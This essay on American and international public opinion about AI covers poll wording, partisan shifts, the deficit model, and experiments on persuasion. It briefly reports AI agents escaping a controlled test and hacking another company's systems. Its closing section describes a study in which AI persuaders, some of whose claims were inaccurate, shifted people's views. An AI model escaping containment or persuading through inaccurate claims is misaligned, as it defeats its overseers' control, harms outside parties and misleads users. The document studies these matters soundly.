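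The party figures are evidence against the simple view that opinion on AI has settled. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose ten points among Democrats and fell ten among Republicans. If each party's supporters are about half of all adults, and few people switched parties, then at least 5% of adults became mainly concerned and at least another 5% stopped being so, leaving the total unchanged. Rutgers found similar offsetting shifts with a different question and a different kind of sample. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at about 46%.

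Many of these people were probably responding to politics. Donald Trump, who returned to the presidency in 2025, favours fast AI development and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Having him in charge may have made Republicans less worried and Democrats more worried. Pew found that the changes came mostly from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and from conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Views among moderates in both parties did not change significantly, so the interpretation that opinions are settled fits them better.

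The summer of 2026 was a harder test of whether people respond to events. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and in September a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly resigned over the danger to humanity. Yet the share of people who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in late September. People learn little about their own daily lives from a break-in at a technology company, so this result doesn't show that they ignored the news. Reuters and Ipsos asked more broadly about AI's impact on society, and the negative share rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a September poll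 for The Economist, gives clearer evidence that the public was reacting.

To tell the two readings apart, researchers would have to compare the same people's answers before and after an incident, as Converse could with his data. Pew could do this because it draws its samples from a standing panel. If someone gave the same answer both times and could explain why the incident had not changed it, that would be evidence of a settled view.

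Democrats and Republicans now differ more over how dangerous AI is than over whether to regulate it. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and in the October Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they wanted strict regulation. In the Ipsos poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. Pollsters disagree about whether age makes a difference.

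### How much AI matters to voters

Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities just before the November elections. In *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living*, Butler reports that the 1,076 adults surveyed by Marquette University Law School in July ranked inflation and the cost of living first and the national economy second. More than 70% of the same adults said that data centres cost more than they were worth.

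Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in the spring to name the three issues that would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation.

In The Argument's poll, too, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, though 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. About 2% of voters did both, since a quarter thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely gave AI that priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to rounding.

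Some of these voters probably don't mean what they say about extinction, and call it likely only because a pollster raised the subject. Others may mean it but think their vote can't do anything about it, especially as half the public trusts neither party on AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told an Associated Press reporter he was worried about self-driving trucks and killer robots, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Boston 25 News). Voters also have rent and grocery bills to pay every month, and those with only two choices may use both on these concerns.

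AI ranks much higher when people can name as many fears as they like. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears questioned 1,221 adults in April. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, lists harm to politics from AI third, with 52% afraid or very afraid of it, and harm to the economy from AI seventh, with 50%. Corrupt officials came first, with 61%. AI's low salience may mean that politicians lose few votes by ignoring it, but many people are still afraid of its effects.

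### Whether people follow the news on AI

Polls suggest that most people are willing to pay attention to AI. In the September Reuters and Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. In Annenberg's survey earlier in the year, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month. Many people are therefore judging something they have tried, more like the wearer of Dewey's shoe than someone guessing about an invention.

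This is evidence against the unwillingness claim in its broadest form, but people can say they follow the news without having read much of it. The claim also concerns sustained attention to how a technology works, which reading a headline about a slowdown doesn't require. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 45% felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%. People who used AI every day averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. These low scores alone don't show that people are unwilling to learn.

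### Opinion in other countries

The United States is one of the more worried countries, and people in richer countries generally expect more harm from AI. Pew surveyed 36 countries in the first half of 2026, 18 of them high-income and 18 middle-income, and Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports the median, or middle, country in each group:

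| Answer | High-income median | Middle-income median |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure about jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing at all about AI | 9% | 28% |

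People in middle-income countries are more often unsure about AI than people in high-income countries, but not noticeably more excited about it. Many have never heard of AI, so some of their answers may not reflect real opinions. Uncertainty explains only part of the difference in expectations about jobs. Among people who gave a definite answer, roughly 70% in the typical high-income country expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with roughly 55% in the typical middle-income country.

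Awareness varies just as much within a country. In Spain, 67% of adults under 35 have heard a lot about AI, compared with 16% of those aged 50 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). A national figure for Spain therefore combines age groups that differ widely in how much they have heard about AI.

Views can also change quickly outside America. The share of Swedish adults under 35 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 24% in 2025 to 45% a year later. They went from being less worried than Swedes aged 50 and over to being about as worried. In America, opposite shifts among supporters of the two parties kept the total steady, but young Swedes had no such offsetting shift. Concern also rose among young people in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

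## How far poll answers depend on the question

The wording, order and answer options of poll questions can create opinions that people did not already hold. The effect is largest when people know little about the subject.

### Opinions on a law that did not exist

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist. HuffPost reports that between 20% and 40% of people gave opinions on this and other laws that were fictitious or almost unknown. The interviewers had not offered "don't know" as an answer, and Bishop suspected that some people were unwilling to admit ignorance. In one experiment, when his team added the option "haven't thought much about this issue", the share with an opinion on the act fell from 24% to 4%.

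Critics of Converse, such as Christopher Achen, blamed unstable answers on vague questions. But answers about a law that does not exist cannot reflect a stable view of it, so at least some survey answers are non-attitudes. It is harder to say how common they are on real issues. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed experiments in which offering an explicit "don't know" typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 points. He also cited a Gallup poll in which 96% had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget, though a third either wrongly believed the budget was balanced or did not know. Those people may still have had a real view, since someone can want the government to balance its budget without knowing whether it does.

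Opinions on a fictitious law can follow party cues. When HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated Bishop's test online in 2013, with "unsure" as an option, 15% gave an opinion. They told another group that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they attributed the same idea to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. Such cues may also explain some of the recent divergence between the parties on AI.

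In *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, Jones reports that 18% of respondents in Britain gave an opinion on the act, which is fictitious. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that British people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on issues that did not exist. The link was stronger when the interviewer asked about their interest first, perhaps because people who had just claimed to follow politics were embarrassed to admit ignorance.

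### Leading questions and agreement bias

YouGov measured the effect of leading questions by randomly giving British people one of three questions about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. The first asked whether they agreed that Britain should leave so that it could better control its borders. The second asked whether they agreed that Britain should stay in so that everyone's rights had legal protection. The third gave no reasons.

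| Question | Leave | Stay | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reason to leave | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| With a reason to stay | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Neutral | 20% | 48% | 32% |

Giving people a reason to stay added 13 points to "stay" and lowered the share giving neither answer by about as much, without reducing support for leaving. Giving them a reason to leave cut support for staying by seven points, but most of the gain for "leave" also came from people who would otherwise have given neither answer. Leading questions seem to work mainly on people without a firm view, and many people may not have one on AI.

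People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, a tendency called acquiescence bias. When YouGov asked whether the British government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount to help Ukraine, 17% said too little. When it asked whether people agreed that the government was not doing enough, 22% agreed, and this rose to 24% when the question said "agree or disagree". *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* shows that this bias makes false beliefs look more common than they are.

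Several striking results on AI come from questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (*AI Toplines*, 2026). If agreement bias added seven points, 79% would still want one. A bigger problem is that the question mentioned no drawbacks, and few people would reject an off switch that had none. Support was 59% when the institute asked about government safety testing and gave arguments for and against. The 27-point gap does not measure agreement bias, because the two questions were about different policies.

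A split-sample test, which randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, is the cleanest way to measure such effects. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* records one from 2018, in which researchers asked Americans whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. Between 82% and 84% of each group agreed, so the choice of noun made little difference. But all three groups saw an agree-or-disagree question, so the test can't measure agreement bias. The result is also a poor measure of opposition to AI, because in the same survey 41% supported developing AI and only 22% opposed it.

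Descriptions of AI may matter more than its name. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) ran a poll without that description, and 48% expected more good than harm. The description may have made people think of hostile machines, but the polls also used different samples and answer options. In Monmouth's poll, 46% expected equal good and harm. Rethink Priorities let people lean slightly one way, and only 19% chose an even balance.

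Support for a pause in AI research was more consistent that spring. YouGov found between 58% and 61% in favour across three wordings, one of which included a statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The size of the majority depended on the wording, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in each version.

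### One ban with two levels of support

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked the voters in its June survey about three policies for data centres in their own community. An unregulated policy would allow the centres, with no extra rules for AI. A regulated policy would allow them but put guardrails on the AI systems, which could include safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers. A ban would allow no new centres. The voters compared two policies at a time:

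- A ban beat unregulated centres by 57% to 21%.
- Regulated centres beat unregulated ones by 73% to 6%.
- Regulated centres beat a ban by 47% to 38%.

Support for the same ban was therefore 19 points lower when the alternative was regulated centres. All three results fit one ranking, with regulated centres first, a ban second and unregulated centres last, so they need not reflect confusion. Someone with that ranking would choose a ban over unregulated centres but not over regulated ones.

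Individual voters could also have been perfectly consistent. The following imaginary group of 100 voters would produce the institute's results, to within a point of rounding:

| Voters | Order of preference | Ban or unregulated? | Ban or regulated? | Regulated or unregulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Ban, regulated, unregulated | Ban | Ban | Regulated |
| 19 | Regulated, ban, unregulated | Ban | Regulated | Regulated |
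| 15 | Regulated, unregulated, ban | Unregulated | Regulated | Regulated |
| 6 | Unregulated, regulated, ban | Unregulated | Regulated | Unregulated |
| 7 | Regulated over a ban, otherwise mostly unsure | Unsure | Regulated | 1 regulated, 6 unsure |
| 15 | Unsure throughout | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure |

The 19 voters in the second row account for the whole shift, and none of them changes their mind. Other mixtures of voters would also fit the totals, including some with confused voters. The questionnaire does not indicate that any of the three questions went to only part of the sample, so the institute could probably check which mixture is right by looking at each person's three answers together.

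The questions on advanced AI follow the same pattern, with mandatory guardrails ranked first, a temporary ban on more powerful systems second, and no regulation last. Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and the ban by 66% to 21%, while the ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban was 42 points higher when the alternative was no regulation than when it was guardrails, and voters who consistently hold this ranking can account for the whole difference. A legislator who saw only the 63% might think voters were demanding a ban, when most of them would rather have guardrails.

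People seem less decided when they choose from a longer list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,000 adults who could choose several policies. No policy had majority support. The most popular, a tax on AI companies to pay for a dividend to all Americans, got 39.9%, and a ban on using AI got 17.7%. Wanting policymakers to do nothing was unpopular in this format too, at 8.7%.

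### Polls from sponsors with a cause

The AI Policy Institute describes its results more favourably than the data support. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails, but only 47% chose one over a ban. The 73% majority appeared when the only alternative was a data centre without rules. The institute says it paired most policy options with their strongest objections, yet neither set of three pairings mentions any cost of guardrails. Before the data centre questions, voters had answered a long series of questions that mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and losing control of AI, which may have made guardrails more attractive.

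Climate Power, a group that promotes clean energy, commissioned Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), which reports that voters are receptive to local data centres powered by wind and solar. This finding and the institute's may both be true, since people probably prefer a data centre with almost any attractive condition to one without. But neither poll shows which condition matters most. The institute's guardrails did not address electricity costs or water use, the reasons opponents most often gave Quinnipiac.

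A favourable description can raise support for data centres even when the question sets no condition. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centres power the internet for things like telehealth, education and smartphones, then found that 49% favoured one in their community and 40% opposed it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports 61% opposition in June and July. Part of the gap is probably a real change in opinion, because opposition in Annenberg's surveys rose from 49% to 61% in four months. But even the earlier 49% was higher than Napolitan's 40%, so the description or the sample probably mattered too.

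The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute first gave people short descriptions of the technology. This was reasonable because many would not have known the terms, but it meant that their answers partly depended on the institute's descriptions.

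The condition "until proven safe" also groups people who expect proof next year, and so want a short delay, with people who think proof is impossible, and so want a permanent ban. When the institute asked about "expert-level" AI, 40% wanted to halt development until it was proven safe and 17% wanted to stop it for good. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll had a similar condition. Neither poll shows what evidence people would accept as proof, though a law would have to define that evidence.

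### Likely extinction and the likeliest extinction

Many people will say that AI could endanger humanity, but few name it as the greatest danger. These answers all come from American polls in the spring of 2023, when Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults and compared its results with YouGov's:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction, with no time limit? (YouGov) | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
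| How likely is it within 50 years? (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| How likely is it within 10 years? (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
| Which cause of extinction is most likely? (Rethink Priorities) | AI | 4% |

The answers are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% from AI and 15% from nuclear war will choose nuclear war, as 42% did, and so will someone who isn't worried about AI at all. The 4% is therefore a poor measure of how many people take the risk seriously. The 44% is also a poor measure of how many expect AI to kill everyone in their lifetime, because YouGov set no time limit. People can also think something is likely without worrying about it. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life.

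These figures are from 2023, and people may rank the dangers differently now. But pollsters who ask only about extinction from AI will probably still get higher figures than pollsters who ask people to rank it against nuclear war.

### Whether the young are more worried

Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more negative about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But the ABC and AP-NORC polls in the autumn, and Gallup's 2026 poll, found young people more negative than older ones.

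One possible explanation is how respondents were recruited. The institute used opt-in panels, while AP-NORC recruits people at random. The poll that wrongly suggested widespread Holocaust denial among young Americans also used opt-in panels. Both the institute and AP-NORC try to reduce the effect of careless answers. AP-NORC (2026) discarded 107 interviews from its May survey because people had rushed, skipped half the questions or given the same answer throughout, and the institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

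Careless answers alone are unlikely to explain the institute's result. Two of its six answer options expressed concern, so people clicking at random would choose one of them a third of the time. About two-thirds of young respondents would have to click at random to lower their group's concern from the survey's average of 56% to 41%. The sample could still be unusual in other ways. It included only likely voters, and young people who join online panels may like technology more than others their age. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* warns against dismissing all opt-in polls because of one bad result, but advises caution with findings about small groups such as the young.

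The institute says YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so both sets of results could be skewed in the same way.

The question's wording is the other possible explanation, and it has better evidence. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the oldest people were the most supportive of a pause in AI research but the least likely to expect extinction from AI, so whether they looked more or less worried than younger people depended on the question. Pew's 2023 survey, which used a random sample, asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI, much as the institute did. It found that 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned, compared with 42% of those under 30. The institute's pattern can therefore appear in a random sample when the question is similar. An older person who has little use for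 AI may easily be more concerned than excited, while a younger person may enjoy using it and still expect it to do more harm than good.

But wording can't easily explain all of the conflict. Young people in the institute's survey were also less likely to favour an off switch (74%, compared with 86% overall) and required government review (50%, compared with 65%). Pew's figures also predate the rise in pessimism that Gallup found among the young. To settle the conflict, a pollster would have to ask the same random sample both the concern question and the harm question. Until then, politicians have little basis for claiming that either the young or the old are more worried.

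### Choosing between packages

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for work, policing and war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, had governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied nationally or internationally. Before each set of three pairs, people read about the benefits and risks of AI.

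This method reduces several problems with ordinary polls. People choose between proposals instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so a tendency to agree doesn't skew the results. A habit of choosing the proposal on the left cancels out because each feature appears equally often on both sides. People also have to make trade-offs, since the proposal with the aim they prefer may come with rule-makers they distrust.

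People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 points. That gap understates the preference for safety, because about 43% of pairs contained two proposals with the same aim. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The margin was wider in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 69% wanted the government to focus more on safety review and 19% wanted it to focus more on opportunity. The samples and questions differ, but some people who choose safety when asked about it directly may give it up for other things they want.

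The preference for governments over firms was only about a quarter as strong, and so was the preference for international over national rules. In China, the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms to governments. Americans preferred safety and government rule-making but had no clear preference between national and international rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked American voters whether they supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, 55% did and 26% did not. The two American results are compatible, because someone can support international standards and be equally happy with national ones.

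Conjoint experiments still depend on wording. Lundgren and Tallberg described the safety aim as protecting people "against AI harms", but their description of the innovation aim did not name a benefit such as new medicines. Every proposal was a form of regulation, so respondents could not choose to have none. They asked separately whether AI requires regulation, and people in all seven countries tended to say yes, but that was an agree-or-disagree question.

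## Whether knowing more changes people's views

Surveys can show whether people who know more about a technology support it more, as the deficit model predicts, but only experiments can show whether teaching people changes their views.

### Science quizzes and support for science

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys taken in 40 countries since 1989. In each survey, people took a quiz, with true-or-false items such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and gave their views on science or particular technologies. Among people of the same age, sex and education, those with higher quiz scores had slightly more favourable views. The average coefficient was 0.08, where 0 means no link and 1 is about the strongest link possible.

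For attitudes to science in general, the coefficient was 0.14, which is still weak. Someone who outscores 84% of people on the quiz would, on average, be more favourable to science than about 56% of people, compared with 50% for someone with an average score.

The link between knowledge of science and attitudes varied by technology. For nuclear power and genetic medicine, it was not clearly different from the link for science in general. For genetically modified (GM) food it was roughly zero, and people who knew more science were very slightly less favourable to environmental science. Scores on a biology and genetics quiz predicted views on GM food better than scores on a general science quiz did, with a coefficient of about 0.07. Knowledge of the specific technology may therefore matter slightly more than general knowledge of science.

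Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive link between scientific knowledge and attitudes to science in all but one of 144 countries. The deficit model is therefore right that the link is positive, but judging by Allum's figures, ignorance can explain little of people's opposition to a technology. Short quizzes measure knowledge crudely, so the true link may be somewhat stronger.

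Allum and colleagues did not claim that knowledge causes support. People who already like science may simply learn more of it.

### Balanced information and divided readers

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether information changes people's views of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes their December 2006 experiment with 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as faster computers and food containers that kill bacteria, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater.

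Of those who read only the definition, 53% had never heard of nanotechnology and another 28% had heard a little. Yet only 11% were unsure whether its risks outweighed its benefits, so many of the answers were probably non-attitudes. Among the few who had heard more, 81% thought the benefits were greater, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. If knowledge had caused that gap, the extra paragraphs should have made readers more favourable. They had no effect on average, but they moved people with different values in different directions.

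The researchers had sorted people by their values. Individualists want government to leave people and markets alone, while communitarians put the needs of the group first. Hierarchists accept differences of rank that egalitarians want to reduce. This table gives average answers on a four-point scale, where higher numbers mean more benefit and less risk:

| Group | Definition only | Definition and balanced text | Difference |
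|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Kahan calls the cause cultural cognition, the tendency to believe whatever facts about a risk fit one's values. An individualist who admires business is reluctant to believe that its products are dangerous, because the government might then restrict them, while an egalitarian who blames business for inequality readily believes they are.

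Values may also explain why people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. They were also less worried than others about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, and they can't have got those views from reading about nanotechnology. Kahan says in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who are "enthused by technology" tend to learn about new technologies first. The journal version of the experiment, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), tested the "familiarity hypothesis" that support will grow with awareness.

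The experiment is better evidence against that hypothesis than for cultural cognition. The differences are small, and only about 350 people read the balanced text, perhaps 90 in each of the four groups. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a shift in the predicted direction to count as significant. And the text was only two paragraphs long, too short to teach readers much.

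The question also mixed facts with values. Someone who cares a lot about better consumer products can reasonably give those benefits more weight than someone who doesn't, even if both understood the text equally well. The readers' disagreement may therefore have reflected different values rather than bias.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises two more experiments by Kahan's team. In one, people read the arguments attributed to invented experts. They tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When people saw experts with values like their own on both sides, their views converged. Trust explains this more easily than a disagreement over what matters. Trust may also help explain the recent split between Democrats and Republicans over AI.

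In the other experiment, the researchers varied which use of nanotechnology they emphasised. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists more favourable to nanotechnology and egalitarians less so, while emphasising pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Telling people that nanotechnology could reduce some other danger, such as arsenic in groundwater, made them more worried about nanotechnology itself. A company that advertises AI as a defence against bioweapons might likewise make people more worried about AI.

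More scientific skill does not remove these divisions. In a 2012 study of opinion on climate change, Kahan and other colleagues found that the Americans who were best at science and maths were the most divided along the lines of their values. If a lack of skill caused the disagreement, the most skilled people should have disagreed least.

### Confident opponents

Some opponents of a technology do know less than they think. Philip Fernbach and colleagues, in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), asked a representative sample of Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then gave them a quiz on science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored and the higher they rated their own understanding. The researchers found a similar pattern in France and Germany, and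 for gene therapy, but not for climate change. In 2022 Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others reported the same pattern for Covid vaccines and for seven scientific controversies taken together.

This is consistent with Allum's finding that general science knowledge has almost no link with views on GM food. Allum's result is an average across everyone, while Fernbach's most striking result is about people with extreme views. People with milder doubts are not necessarily overconfident.

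The quiz may also have missed what some opponents know. Someone who objects to a few companies controlling the seed supply could know a lot about seed patents and still believe that ordinary tomatoes have no genes. That person might have good reason to rate their understanding of GM food highly. But this can't fully explain why self-ratings rose as scores fell unless extreme opponents generally know more than others about matters outside the quiz, which nobody has shown.

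Enough teaching may still change people's views. In a 2019 study by Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues, students who spent five weeks learning the science behind GM food became more positive about it. This is the best evidence here for the deficit model, but the participants were students in a study. Strong opponents who believe they already understand GM food are probably the least likely to take a five-week course.

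### What people know about AI

Using AI seems to teach people little about how it works. In the Rutgers test, daily users scored barely above average, though most said they understood the basics. Here the overconfidence is among AI's heaviest users rather than its strongest opponents.

People who know more about AI may even be less keen to use it. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were typically more willing to use it. They were more likely to see AI as magical and feel awe at what it did, but also more likely to find it unethical or frightening. So people who knew more were less keen to use AI but also less afraid of it, and neither the deficit model nor its opposite fits both results.

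It is harder to say whether using AI makes people worry less. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to Pew, while the share more concerned than excited about AI stayed close to half. If trying a chatbot reassured most people, concern should have fallen, unless bad news about AI offset the effect. Comparing users with non-users would not answer the question, because people who like AI probably try it first, just as people who liked technology were the first to hear of nanotechnology. Researchers would have to give AI tools to some participants at random and compare their views months later with those of the participants who did not get them.

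In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) review 251 studies and argue that support for AI depends on ethical concerns and trust in the institutions that use it, as well as on knowledge. A patient who knows nothing about the software may accept an AI diagnosis because she trusts her hospital. She could be right to accept it if the hospital checks its software well.

### Headlines about extinction

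Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harms it already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

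Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was on the edge of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. People thought AI more likely to cause present harms than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

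This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But people can give every risk a high score on a rating scale, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews evidence on policy and public debate, and finds that attention to present harms has held up or grown. It might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, but critics who say this talk distracts from present harms have not yet shown that it does.

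Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend that campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, because warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. Message tests measure how strongly arguments move people, and the most effective argument may not be the soundest.

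### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions for about 50 minutes, first from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who also raised counterarguments, and then from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people completed a survey both before and after the event.

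Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies were largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average, a better guide to how much views changed, rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

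It is very unlikely that 29 rises and six falls happened by chance, but a control group would have helped to show what caused them. The organisers could have admitted a random half of the applicants and surveyed the other half on the same evening. Even then, they could not have told whether people found the arguments convincing or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. To distinguish between these, they would also have needed a similar event with an equally good speaker on the other side. The survey was anonymous, which probably reduced the pressure.

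The audience had chosen to hear about this book, and 93% of those surveyed already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the general public would think after the same talk. People who found the talk unconvincing may also have been more likely to leave without filling in the second survey.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who had changed their minds may have decided they had known less than they thought. Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

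People, especially the newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but people can also feel more confident and better informed after hearing things that aren't true.

### Being persuaded without learning

People learn from an argument when true and relevant information changes their minds, but they can also be persuaded without such information. Surveys taken before and after the argument can't distinguish the two, so researchers need to know whether the claims that changed people's minds were accurate.

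*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and humans change people's views. In most of its experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and who could prepare in advance and earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI moved people's ratings by about 13 points, the debaters by about 8, and ordinary people by about 5.

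AI seems to have won by producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people's views changed very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. People were also barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. The researchers did not vary accuracy at random, so they can't rule out that false claims appeared in conversations that were persuasive for other reasons. But the results are a strong reason not to treat a feeling of having learned something, or the extra confidence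 at Harvard, as evidence of learning.

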